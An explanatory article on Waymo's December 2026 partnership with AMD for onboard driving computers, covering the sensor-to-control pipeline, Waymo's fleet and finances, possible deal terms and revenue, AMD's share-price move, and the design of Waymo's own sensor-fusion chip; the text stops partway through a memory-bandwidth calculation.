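# Waymo's December 2026 agreement to use AMD processors in its driverless cars

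## Waymo, AMD and the computer inside a driverless car

On 1 December 2026, the chip designer AMD and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company majority-owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a multiyear partnership. Waymo will use AMD embedded processors, including the x86 type common in PCs, in its cars' onboard computers (Mitchell, 2026, *Waymo taps AMD chips for autonomous driving compute*).

A Waymo taxi has nobody at the wheel, so an onboard computer has to turn sensor readings into steering and braking. Waymo calls the sensors, onboard computer and software together the Waymo Driver.

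### One moment of driving

Waymo's current system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). Cameras are best at fine detail, such as the lettering on a sign. A lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the echo from a cyclist 30 metres away comes back after roughly 200 nanoseconds. Many thousands of these echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Because a lidar supplies its own light, it works better than a camera in the dark. Radar does something similar with radio waves, and the change in frequency between the outgoing wave and its echo gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding.

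The sensors' raw data consists of brightness values, distances and speeds. Perception software identifies objects such as cyclists in that data. It relies heavily on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Because the sensors record the street from different positions and angles, the software first has to bring their readings into one frame of reference before it can treat a patch of pixels and a clump of lidar points as the same object. Engineers call this step sensor fusion. Perception software then produces something like a list: a cyclist, 30 metres ahead and two to the left, moving right at three metres a second; a van, stationary; a green light. It usually also forecasts where each moving object will be over the next few seconds.

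Planning starts from that list and the car's position on the road. The software compares possible paths, such as braking in lane, easing off to let the cyclist through, or moving over, and scores each one for collision risk, compliance with traffic law and passenger comfort. Control then converts the chosen path into steering and braking commands. It corrects them as the car responds, since the brakes slow the car less on a wet road than on a dry one. The sequence then repeats with newer sensor data.

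Perception, planning and control are jobs that driving software does, and Waymo uses these three terms for its own software. Developers draw the boundaries between the jobs in different places, and one large neural network can do parts of several.

### Why the work happens in the car

Two Waymo engineers write in a company blog post, *A look under our trunk* (2026), that the system makes its real-time decisions entirely onboard, within milliseconds. It does not leave these decisions to a remote data centre, even though one would have far more computing power.

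Delay is the obvious problem with controlling a car from a data centre. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 13.4 metres a second. If the trip over a mobile network to the data centre and back took 150 milliseconds (an assumed figure), the car would travel about two metres before any command could arrive, and further while the computation ran.

The cameras also produce far more raw data than a mobile connection could upload. If each of the 13 cameras has 8 million pixels, takes 30 pictures a second and records 12 bits per pixel (the per-camera figures are invented round numbers), together they produce about 37 gigabits a second. A mobile connection that uploads 37 megabits a second, also an assumption, would carry a thousandth of that. Compression would shrink the stream a great deal, but it takes time and discards faint detail that perception software needs at night.

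The deciding problem is probably that a connection can drop out. Networks get faster, and an average delay might be tolerable for most of a journey, but if the connection drops in a tunnel or a crowded neighbourhood just as the cyclist appears, there is no driver to take over.

Waymo's cars do use a connection for less urgent problems. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 stops in the company's California filings for the third quarter of 2026 at which a remote team helped a car, or about four for every 100 rides. This kind of help works when a car can wait for an answer, but not when it has to brake for a cyclist.

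### The chips and their jobs

No single type of chip is good at everything in this sequence, and Waymo's onboard computer contains several.

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor in any PC. It has a modest number of powerful cores. Each core can work through its own list of instructions, which may include many decisions, such as what to do if the light is yellow and the stopping distance is too short. CPUs are also good at coordinating other chips, which involves collecting incoming data, sending each piece to the right place, starting each task on time and keeping records. Waymo lists these duties (orchestration, data movement and logging) as the work outside machine learning that its computer must handle. A CPU can also do more of the driving itself. AMD reports that its CPUs gather the sensor data, plan the path and work out the vehicle's location, a task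 called localization, in driverless trucks from the company Kodiak AI.

Neural networks require a different kind of computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, with no decisions between them. A CPU can do this arithmetic, but most of its circuitry is for other purposes. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Chip companies developed GPUs to draw images, and researchers later found that the design suits neural networks. In a car, a GPU is therefore most useful for perception and any parts of planning that use a neural network. Waymo's computer includes GPUs, but the company has not said which of these stages use them.

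An accelerator is more specialized still. It is a chip, or a block within a chip, that does one class of computation fast and does little else. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip that engineers design for a fixed set of tasks, and it may contain several accelerators. Specialization increases speed and saves power, but nobody can rearrange the circuits after manufacture, so a task the designers did not foresee may run badly or not at all. Waymo's own ASIC works at the start of the sequence, where it cleans up and combines the raw sensor data.

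Companies usually advertise such chips in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. At 1,000 TOPS, the layer described above, with its two million operations, would take two billionths of a second. Real chips are slower because their arithmetic units spend part of the time waiting for data from memory. The figure also depends on the number format. Many chips can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two TOPS figures are comparable only if both use the same format. TOPS is nearly useless for measuring a CPU, whose work is mostly decisions and coordination, so it is the wrong way to judge at least the x86 part of the AMD agreement.

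x86 is an instruction set, the list of elementary commands that a processor can carry out. AMD's and Intel's main CPUs use x86, while the processors in phones and many car computers use a different set, Arm. Before a program can run, a tool called a compiler translates it into the commands of one instruction set, and a program compiled for x86 does not run directly on an Arm chip. An x86 CPU does the same jobs in the driving sequence as any other CPU, but its instruction set affects which software it can run.

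"Embedded", by contrast, means that a company sells the processor for building into a machine. It can have the same cores as a PC processor, but the maker usually promises to supply it for many years and approves it for a wider range of temperatures. Both of these matter in a taxi. Waymo's computer has to survive constant vibration, shocks, Midwestern winters and Phoenix summers, and it shares the vehicle's liquid cooling.

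### Waymo's cars and the size of its service

Waymo began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project and became a separate company under Alphabet in 2016. Alphabet remains the majority investor, but outsiders now provide much of the funding. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion investment round in February 2026 that valued the company at $126 billion. A $5 billion loan followed in October, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Waymo's own profit or loss is not public, but the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other young businesses took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion.

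Waymo's fleet mixes different vehicles and generations of the Waymo Driver. La Rocco writes in *Robotaxis* that the sixth generation has made fully driverless trips since February 2026 and fits several vehicles, including the Ojai van and the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Jaguar I-Pace cars with older generations remain in service for now, but the still older Chrysler Pacifica minivans are no longer in service. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the Ojai for Waymo, according to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* (2026). On 19 August, Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that the vans were open to every rider in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

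Accounts differ on when the Hyundai joined Waymo's fleet. SiliconANGLE counted it in the fleet in August, when most of the vehicles were still Jaguars, but the forecasting site FutureSearch puts the arrival of new Hyundai cars in December. Both could be right if the earlier cars were for testing. Either way, Waymo has more than one onboard computer design on the road, and the companies have not said which vehicles will get AMD's processors.

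In August 2026 Waymo reported having about 4,000 vehicles and completing around 500,000 paid trips a week, figures that The Next Web notes no outside body has audited. FutureSearch gives the newest vehicle count, 4,488, based on safety recall filings from November 2026, and lists 3,871 for June. A recall covers vehicles with a particular fault, so the count may differ from the number of cars available to riders on a given day. In the latest public statement on trips, on 17 November, a Waymo spokesperson cited more than half a million a week, about what the company had announced in March.

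The figures for California are more exact because Waymo has to file them with the state's utilities regulator. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard. If the national total was then near 500,000 a week, California accounted for roughly seven rides in ten. The cars are a little more spread out. Bloomberg's estimates for the start of September, which Herger (2026) cites in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, put more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, with a few dozen each in some of the newest markets.

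The number of rides is an imperfect measure of how heavily the hardware is used. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, and the onboard computer has to drive those miles to the same standard. According to FutureSearch, the whole fleet was covering about 6 million miles a week by late November. That is about 1,300 miles for each of its 4,488 vehicles, several times what a private car usually covers. Such heavy use is a reason to want chips that tolerate long hours of heat and vibration.

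The number of cities has grown faster than the number of cars. Waymo served 11 US cities in August and 14 at the beginning of September, when it opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By 30 October it was in 15, with 15 more on its list and plans for London and Tokyo, and the companies' December announcement still gave the number as 15. Waymo has also expanded its existing service areas, adding nearly 250 square miles across five markets in late October, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

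Freeways are the exception to this growth. In November, California barred Waymo from them after its cars drove into work zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

### AMD and its embedded business

AMD, short for Advanced Micro Devices, designs chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture them. It is best known for CPUs and GPUs for PCs, and also designs the main chips of the PlayStation and Xbox consoles. For data centres it sells EPYC server CPUs and Instinct accelerators for AI. In 2025 AMD presented a new Instinct series and plans for complete racks of AI hardware, a market in which it competes with Nvidia.

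The Waymo agreement concerns AMD's embedded division, a less visible part of the company that sells chips to makers of machines such as factory robots, medical scanners, network equipment and cars. Some of these chips are x86 processors closely related to AMD's PC and server CPUs. Others came from Xilinx, a chip company AMD bought in 2022.

Xilinx specialized in the FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections the customer sets after manufacture by loading a configuration. Engineers can use it to build a circuit for one task, such as receiving the signals from several cameras and synchronizing them. Data passes through such a circuit with a short and very consistent delay. If the carmaker changes the camera, the engineers can load a new configuration, which an ASIC would not allow. But an FPGA generally needs more silicon and more power than an ASIC for the same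 job. Xilinx also sold chips that combine this programmable circuitry with ordinary CPU cores, and AMD still sells them.

The CPU cores in those combined chips are mostly Arm. The companies specify x86, so at least part of what Waymo is buying must come from AMD's own line of CPUs. They also mention a range of embedded technologies, which could include Xilinx's chips.

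## What the companies agreed in December 2026

Waymo's post of 1 December is titled "Waymo Selects AMD to Help Power Autonomous Driving Compute at Scale". The title contains most of what is publicly known about the agreement: Waymo has picked AMD as a supplier, AMD's chips will do part of the computing, and Waymo expects to need a lot of computing as its fleet grows.

### The announcement

AMD's chips are for what Mitchell calls key functions of Waymo's driving system. They go into the cars, so the agreement is separate from any AMD hardware Waymo may use in data centres to train its software. The chips will support perception, planning and real-time control. A chip can support perception by running the neural network itself or just by passing camera data to another chip, so the list of tasks doesn't show how much of the driving AMD's chips will do.

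Each company supplied a statement from an executive. Satish Jeyachandran, Waymo's vice president of engineering, called onboard compute "an integral part of the Waymo Driver" and said that AMD provides "powerful building blocks" for it. He added that AMD's range of products "complements Waymo's proprietary technology and broader partner ecosystem". That phrase is probably the most informative in the announcement, because Waymo's proprietary technology includes its own ASIC, and a product that complements the ASIC does not replace it. La Rocco also concludes that Waymo is not giving up its own chip development.

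Salil Raje, who runs AMD's embedded division, called autonomous driving one of the "most transformative applications" of "physical AI", AMD's term for AI systems that sense and act in the real world. He said that AMD, together with Waymo, is "providing the processing power to make daily travel safer and more accessible". His statement contains no technical detail. AMD will presumably book the sales as embedded revenue, since Raje runs that division. Waymo also repeated its claim to be up to 20 times safer than human drivers, which applies to the whole Waymo Driver, not just AMD's part of it.

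### What the companies left out

The companies named no chip model, price, quantity, duration or start date. They did not say which of Waymo's vehicles will carry the chips or whether the agreement is exclusive.

A model name would be the most useful of these to an outsider. Chip companies publish specifications for their embedded processors, so outsiders could look up the number of cores, the power consumption and the temperature range, and roughly estimate the price. Without the name, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether Waymo is buying a low-power chip with a few cores or something close to a server processor.

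Without a start date, the timing of the chips' use in Waymo's cars is also unclear, and the term "multiyear" rules out only a one-year deal. After choosing a processor, engineers have to design a circuit board around it, adapt their software and test the result in heat, cold and vibration, which commonly takes a year or more. If Waymo chose the chips recently, cars using them may not carry paying riders before 2028. If it chose them years ago and is only now announcing it, they may already be on the road.

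Some of this secrecy is ordinary. A supplier does not want its other customers to see what one of them pays, and Waymo's rivals would like to know what is in its computer. But AMD has disclosed more about other customers. It named the processor family for Kodiak's driverless trucks, EPYC. When AMD (2025) announced its agreement with OpenAI, it gave the product (the Instinct MI450 series), the volume (6 gigawatts, measured by the electrical power the chips will draw) and a start for the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. The Waymo announcement gives no product, volume or start date.

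### What kind of agreement it is

"Partnership" has no fixed legal meaning. It could mean a supplier selection, a binding purchase commitment, joint chip development or an exclusive contract, and one contract can combine several of these.

In a supplier selection, which chip companies call a design win, the customer chooses a supplier's part and designs its machine around it. The selection alone does not oblige the customer to buy anything, and the supplier earns money only as orders come in. It is still valuable to the supplier because the customer would have to redo much of the engineering to switch. Suppose Waymo designs a board for an AMD processor and plans to build 10,000 cars in a year, but builds only 3,000 (both numbers are invented). AMD would sell 70% fewer chips than it hoped and might have no claim to compensation, but it would probably keep the business for as long as Waymo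 used that board.

A binding purchase commitment puts more of the risk on the customer. Waymo would promise to buy a minimum quantity, or to pay a penalty if it bought less, and AMD could rely on that promise to reserve manufacturing capacity. In the example above, Waymo would owe AMD money for the 7,000 cars it did not build.

In joint chip development, engineers from both companies design a new chip, usually under terms that set who owns the design and who else may buy it. AMD does this kind of work for game consoles, among other products. It also announced such a deal with Meta, for a custom Instinct GPU optimized for Meta's workloads, and said the two companies would align their plans for future chips, systems and software.

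An exclusive contract can bind either side. Waymo could promise to buy a certain kind of chip only from AMD, or AMD could promise not to sell that chip to other robotaxi companies.

The published wording fits a supplier selection, and nothing in it indicates joint development. Waymo uses the verb "selects", both executives describe AMD as providing something it already has, and "building blocks" suggests standard products. Exclusivity across the whole computer is very unlikely, because Jeyachandran mentioned other partners and The Next Web observed in August that Waymo had not dropped Nvidia. AMD also already sells to Kodiak. The companies' statements would still allow a narrower promise, such as using only AMD for the x86 processor in one generation of the computer.

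A purchase commitment is the hardest to judge. The companies mention none, but they disclosed no commercial terms at all, so the omission is only weak evidence that none exists. Even a stated volume would not settle the question. AMD calls its Meta agreement "definitive", meaning a final contract rather than a letter of intent, yet the volume is "up to" 6 gigawatts, which is only a maximum. The companies disclosed neither a maximum nor a minimum for Waymo, so what they have said does not support treating the agreement as a guaranteed order.

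### AMD was already a supplier

Waymo was already working with AMD before the December agreement. In its August 2026 post on the onboard computer, Waymo named AMD among the partners it works with to deliver its computing system, together with Nvidia and several makers of memory and other chips. Headlines such as La Rocco's, which has Waymo relying on AMD's x86 processors "künftig auch", or "in future also", can give the impression that AMD is a new partner.

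The December praise for AMD appears to be adapted from Waymo's August paragraph about seven suppliers. In August, Waymo credited its partners' "world-class computing solutions" with helping it to "scale our technology efficiently". In December, Jeyachandran called AMD a "world-class computing solution provider" that is "helping us scale our technology efficiently". The similarity proves nothing about the contract, but it suggests that the companies are publicizing an existing relationship rather than starting a new one.

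The December announcement adds a few facts. In August, AMD appeared on a list with no product specified. The companies have now said that the products include x86 processors, that they will be used in the car, and that the arrangement will last more than a year. AMD has also publicly backed the arrangement, in a quotation from a senior executive.

It is less clear what AMD supplied before December. In its August post, Waymo said that its computer contains CPUs but did not name their maker. If they are AMD's, the December agreement may just continue the supply, perhaps into the next generation of the computer. AMD may instead have been supplying programmable chips from the former Xilinx business, in which case the x86 processors would be new. Waymo could also have been only testing AMD parts. That seems less likely, because the August post is about a computer that was already driving passengers,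 but a company can thank a partner for work on hardware it has not yet shipped.

La Rocco sees the agreement as an expansion of Alphabet's work with selected suppliers, which is a sensible reading given how little detail the announcement contains. Whether it is an expansion or a first contract also affects how much new revenue AMD would get. If AMD's chips are already in Waymo's cars, AMD's results already include some of the revenue, and only the growth would be new.

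### What the agreement could be worth

AMD's annual sales to Waymo are roughly the number of vehicles Waymo builds with AMD chips in a year multiplied by the AMD content per vehicle, which is what Waymo pays AMD for the chips in each car.

annual revenue = vehicles built per year × AMD content per vehicle

Neither quantity is public, so the two cases below use assumed values for both. The percentages are shares of AMD's annualized revenue, calculated as four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

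| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles built per year (assumed) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| AMD content per vehicle (assumed) | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $250 million |
| Share of AMD's embedded revenue | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| Share of AMD's total revenue | 0.04% | 0.5% |

The comparison uses quarterly revenue of $1.109 billion for the embedded division and about $13.4 billion for the whole company. Both figures come from *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's report on AMD's results, and *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) also gives the company total. Multiplying a quarter by four is crude for a company growing this fast. In the full year 2025, AMD's revenue was $34.6 billion, including $3.5 billion from the embedded division (AMD, 2026). The high case is about 7% of that embedded revenue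 and 0.7% of the total.

The agreement could matter to AMD's embedded division but would hardly show in the company's accounts. The division's third-quarter revenue was 29% higher than a year earlier, an increase of about $250 million. In the high case, sales to Waymo would take a full year to bring in that much. 凤凰网 reports a forecast of $17 billion in fourth-quarter revenue for AMD as a whole, plus or minus 3%. That 3% is $510 million, or about two years of sales to Waymo in the high case.

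The assumed figures of 10,000 and 50,000 vehicles a year are both far above Waymo's recent growth. FutureSearch's counts for June and November imply a net gain of about 1,500 vehicles a year, which would bring AMD $3 million at $2,000 each. Even the low case would require Waymo to build more than twice its present fleet every year. But Waymo has new funding for growth, and according to a news item on the investor site Webull, the capacity of its factory in Mesa, Arizona, is heading for tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Although the news item is a weak source and the factory may not produce at full capacity, this evidence makes 10,000 plausible in a year or two and 50,000 possible later.

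The value of the AMD chips in each car is even more of a guess. PC-class embedded processors often cost a few hundred dollars, while the list prices of large server processors are many thousands. Waymo's computer also has two independent halves, so a car may need at least two of whatever Waymo is buying. An estimate of $2,000 per car would be too high if each car uses two modest processors, and $5,000 could be too low if it uses two large ones and some programmable chips.

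To provide 1% of AMD's total revenue at the third-quarter rate, Waymo would have to spend about $535 million a year. At $5,000 per vehicle, that means equipping 107,000 vehicles a year, or a new fleet of today's size about every 15 days. The formula leaves out spare parts and any engineering work that Waymo pays for, but these would have to be enormous to change the result much.

### The share price

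Investors seemed much more excited than this arithmetic would justify. AMD's shares were up more than 7% by early afternoon in New York on 1 December, according to *AMD与Waymo达成自动驾驶合作 股价上涨超7%* (2026), from the Chinese financial feed 中财网. They closed 8.4% higher at $463.70, according to *美股AI芯片板块普遍上涨，超威半导体涨8.40%* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) attributed the rise to Waymo's choice of AMD's processors.

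The rise was therefore about $36 a share. AMD has roughly 1.66 billion shares (its third-quarter net income divided by its earnings per share), so its market value rose by about $60 billion in a day. In the high case above, AMD would need 240 years to receive that much revenue from Waymo, before subtracting the cost of making the chips.

Much of AMD's rise surely had nothing to do with Waymo. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks large chip companies, gained more than 4% the same day. Broadcom rose 5.4% and Arm 4.8%. *美股半导体、存储、光通信全线上涨* (卢, 2026) lists gains of more than 5% for Intel, nearly 6% for the memory maker Micron and more than 9% for Coherent, which makes optical parts. Coherent gained more than AMD, though it had no robotaxi deal.

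Plenty of other news could have lifted the sector. Nvidia released new AI models, and the chip company Cerebras rose 17% after announcing a partnership with Nvidia. Amazon's cloud division and Nvidia introduced new servers. Google said that Oracle and another company would help sell its TPU accelerators. That is evidence of demand for AI chips, but it is hardly good news for AMD, whose Instinct accelerators compete for the same customers.

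AI shares were also rebounding. Choe (2026), in *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*, described them that morning as recovering some of their losses from a brutal sell-off. The chip index had already gained 3.6% on 30 November, the day before the Waymo announcement (Reuters, *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound*, 2026). AMD had fallen especially far, closing at $418.68 on 27 November, some 36% below its October record (EconoTimes, *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High*, 2026). A share that has fallen that much in a sell-off often rises more than others when the market recovers.

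Subtracting the index's gain from AMD's gives a crude estimate of the Waymo news's effect. The difference is a little over 4 percentage points, or about $30 billion, which is still more than 100 years of revenue in the high case. Perhaps investors took the agreement as a sign that AMD will sell to many makers of cars and robots, and priced in those future customers. That would be a more reasonable bet than one on Waymo's orders alone. But a single day's price isn't enough to tell whether investors were making that bet, or whether the gain came from the rebound or from enthusiasm at seeing the two companies in one headline.

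AMD's shares kept rising, to about $490 by 3 December, but fell sharply the next morning to $448.31, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). The drop was larger than the whole gain of 1 December and left the shares below their close on the day of the announcement, though still above their price before the announcement. Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron each lost nearly 8% that morning. International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall* (2026) attributes the fall to a report that OpenAI, the customer with the 6-gigawatt agreement, was behind its revenue target for the quarter, which made investors worry about future spending on AI computing.

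## Waymo's own chip and the work it does

Waymo's post of 20 August 2026, which thanked AMD and six other suppliers, was mainly about Waymo's own chip, an ASIC that TSMC manufactures on a 5-nanometre process. (The number refers to a manufacturing generation and no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.) Four days later, two Waymo engineers, Sabareesh Ravikumar and Pieter Kapsenberg, presented the "Waymo sensor fusion processor" at an annual conference for chip designers, according to the conference's programme (Hot Chips, 2026).

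ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) is the fullest public account of their talk. Its reporter wrote it live during a very fast presentation and warns of "quite a few misses", so some details below could be wrong.

Waymo told the conference that riders can already travel in sixth-generation vehicles that use the chip. Waymo says the older Jaguars have 29 cameras and an onboard computer that combines server-grade CPUs and GPUs.

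### A computer designed around neural networks

Waymo calls its computer "ML-primary" (ML stands for machine learning) and "heterogeneous". An ML-primary computer mostly runs neural networks, and engineers design everything else in it to keep them running without interruption. The opposite would be a computer whose CPUs control the car using hand-written rules and only occasionally run a neural network, for example to read a sign.

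"Heterogeneous" just means that the computer mixes several kinds of processor, in this case Waymo's own machine-learning chips with CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators.

The ASIC works on the early part of the driving sequence. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) divides the company's main AI system, the Waymo Foundation Model, into three parts. A sensor fusion encoder turns camera, lidar and radar data into a set of objects and embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize what the sensors recorded). A driving vision-language model (VLM) handles text as well as sensor data and produces descriptions and reasons. A world decoder produces driving actions and predicts what other road users will do.

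ServeTheHome reports that Waymo built its custom chip, an ASIC, to run the encoder and uses the vision-language model for tasks that can tolerate more delay. The chip therefore mostly handles perception. TechRepublic's *Alphabet’s Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis* (2026) also describes the chip as preparing sensor data, not managing every manoeuvre.

### From raw pixels to a clean image

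Camera data enters the ASIC through MIPI, a standard connection for cameras. The chip stores the raw pixels in memory, handles sensor errors and makes progressively smaller greyscale copies of the image, known as a pyramid. These copies help to line up one image with another, because a rough match between two tiny copies is quick to find and narrows the search on the larger ones.

An image signal processor then turns the raw pixels into a usable picture. Each pixel in a typical colour camera sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it records only one colour. The processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Standard methods can produce false colours, as well as zipper-like patterns along edges. Waymo designed its own method to avoid these errors, which probably matter most for small, distant objects such as a traffic light that covers only a few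 pixels.

The processor also removes noise by comparing successive frames, a technique called temporal denoising. At night a pixel collects so little light that its brightness varies randomly from one frame to the next. Averaging four frames of a still scene halves this noise, because random noise falls with the square root of the number of frames. A moving cyclist would smear, so the software has to line up the frames first, presumably using the grey pyramid. According to ServeTheHome, temporal denoising adds some delay in exchange for a cleaner image. SiliconANGLE describes it as a check that AI models make, but in the Hot Chips talk it is a function of the image signal processor, which runs before the neural networks.

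Headlight glare and tunnel exits put very bright and very dark areas in the same image. The cameras therefore need a high dynamic range, which lets them record detail in both at once.

The image signal processor starts processing a frame while the camera is still reading it out line by line. Its output runs a few hundred lines behind the readout. Assuming a 17-megapixel image has about 3,500 lines, a lag of 300 lines is less than a tenth of a frame.

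Finally, the chip cuts out the regions that the neural networks need and scales each to a suitable size. It might keep every pixel of a traffic light 150 metres away but shrink the image of a van just ahead, which is recognizable in a much smaller copy. It can also adjust the exposure of each region separately.

### How much data the cameras produce

Waymo (2026) gives the resolution of the sixth-generation camera's sensor as 17 megapixels. The company has not published the frame rate or the number of bytes per pixel, and it does not say whether all 13 cameras use this sensor. Assuming that they do, and that each takes 10 pictures a second at 1.5 bytes (12 bits) per pixel, the raw data comes to:

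13 cameras × 17 million pixels × 1.5 bytes × 10 pictures per second ≈ 3.3 gigabytes per second

At 30 pictures a second the total would be 9.9 gigabytes per second.

The ASIC's memory can transfer 273 gigabytes per second, so storing 3.3 gigabytes per second uses just over 1% of its bandwidth. But the chip handles the same pixels repeatedly. It writes the raw image, reads it back for processing, reads earlier frames for denoising, writes the finished pyramid and then reads regions out of it. Assuming six transfers per pixel, 30 pictures a second would use about 60 gigabytes per second, more than a fifth of the bandwidth, before any neural network ran. This is a good reason to compress the pyramid before storing it, as Waymo's chip does.

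Sending raw images to other chips would also take a lot of bandwidth, while embeddings can be far smaller. The ASIC has 25-gigabit Ethernet, and one such link carries at most 3.1 gigabytes per second, slightly less than the cameras produce even at 10 pictures a second.

Waymo cut the number of cameras from 29 in its fifth-generation system to 13 in the sixth, and chose cameras with higher resolution. It says it also moved more of the processing into its own chips instead of using several hardware components.

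### Radar and lidar

An object's distance, speed and direction must be calculated from raw radar data, which looks nothing like an image. In a common design, the radar transmits a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Changes across successive echoes give the speed, and small differences between the signals at neighbouring antennas give the direction. Each calculation can use a fast Fourier transform (FFT), an algorithm that separates a signal into its component frequencies.

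Waymo runs this arithmetic on two GPUs inside the ASIC. Many chips use digital signal processors for this, but Waymo left them out, partly because of the programming skills they require. Nvidia's car computers do the same sequence of calculations on a dedicated block, which processes data from five radars 30 times a second and leaves the GPU free for perception and planning.

In an older arrangement, each radar unit processes its own data and sends the car's computer only a list of detections. A faint echo from a pedestrian beside a truck may be left off that list. If the raw data goes to a central computer instead, the perception software can also use intermediate results that still contain the faint echo. The radar units also become simpler, which Nvidia says cuts their cost by over 30%.

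The ASIC's GPUs also process lidar points. They can arrange the points as seen from the car or from above, and produce separate maps of distance, reflection strength and elongation. Elongation measures how much the laser pulse has stretched by the time it returns, which can help distinguish fog or spray from a solid object.

Some radar and lidar data bypasses these circuits and goes straight to the host, the main computer the ASIC is attached to, by Ethernet. This data therefore does not compete with the GPUs and neural networks for bandwidth.

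### Fusing the sensor data

The part of the ASIC that runs neural networks is called the carTPU. The name recalls Google's TPUs, or tensor processing units, which do similar work in data centres. The carTPU divides its cores among a camera network, a radar network and a fusion network.

For the cyclist 30 metres ahead, the camera network might produce numbers that represent the shape of a person on a bicycle, and the radar network might produce numbers that represent something moving at three metres a second. The fusion network has learned from examples how to combine these numbers with the lidar's precise distance measurement. If low sun blinds the camera, the radar and lidar data can still be enough to show that something is there.

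The camera and radar networks run as many jobs in parallel as they can. Waymo prioritizes low latency for the fusion network because later stages need its output. ServeTheHome mentions no separate lidar network on the carTPU, although lidar embeddings reach the encoder. That network may run on the GPUs, or the reporter may have missed it.

The chip has to run quite different kinds of network, including what Waymo calls "sparse convolutions" and "dense transformers". A convolution applies the same small set of numbers at every position in an image. A sparse one skips the empty positions, which suits lidar because most of the space around a car is empty. A transformer relates every part of its input to every other part, so there is much less to skip.

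### Inside the carTPU

ServeTheHome reports these figures from the talk:

| | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 8-bit integers | 160 TOPS | carTPU |
| Peak speed, 16-bit floating point | 80 TFLOPS | carTPU |
| On-chip memory | 64 MB | carTPU |
| External memory bandwidth | 160 GB/s | carTPU |
| Total bandwidth of the memory in the package | 273 GB/s | whole ASIC |
| Silicon area | 208 mm² | whole ASIC |
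| Design power | under 75 watts | whole ASIC |
| Connections to other chips | PCIe Gen5 (8 lanes), 25-gigabit Ethernet | whole ASIC |

TFLOPS are trillions of floating-point operations per second. Floating-point numbers can represent both very large and very small values. Using 16 bits for each number instead of 8 preserves more detail but halves the carTPU's speed. Waymo said it favours higher precision to keep the data faithful to what the sensors recorded.

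The two bandwidth figures could both be correct. The GPUs and the image signal processor use the same memory as the carTPU, so 160 GB/s may be the carTPU's share of the 273 GB/s.

The carTPU does its arithmetic in an array of processing elements, each with 2 MB of memory beside its arithmetic circuits. ServeTheHome describes the array as "16 processing elements and 2 cores". Sixteen elements would hold only 32 MB, so the 64 MB total suggests two cores with 16 elements each. One set of connections brings the neural network's numbers to the elements, and another lets the elements combine partial results. The array can rearrange its calculations to suit layers of different shapes. Otherwise, a layer with few outputs would leave much of the array idle.

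A separate control block in the ASIC contains small CPU cores that use RISC-V, an open instruction set that is neither x86 nor Arm. These cores do not replace the host's CPU, which could be an AMD x86 processor.

The carTPU's control design makes its timing predictable. An ordinary CPU's timing varies because it runs faster when the data it needs is already in its cache, and loses time when it wrongly predicts which way a program will branch. The carTPU has no caches or branches. It runs what Waymo calls mega-instructions, each lasting about a thousand clock cycles, or a microsecond at an assumed clock speed of 1 gigahertz. The size of the data is fixed in advance. Queues and signals between the units keep calculations and data transfers in the right order, and a unit waits when the queue it feeds is full.

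Most of the complexity therefore moves into the compiler, which translates a whole neural network into a single program before the car drives and divides that program into pieces that fit in the on-chip memory. The drawback is less flexibility. A street may contain three pedestrians or 60, but a network with fixed sizes presumably has to reserve room for a maximum number and leave any unused room empty. Engineers also have to recompile the network whenever they change its structure.

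### Why the on-chip memory matters

The carTPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from external memory. Dividing one speed by the other gives the number of operations it needs to perform on each byte to stay busy:

160 trillion operations per second ÷ 160 billion bytes per second = 1,000 operations per byte

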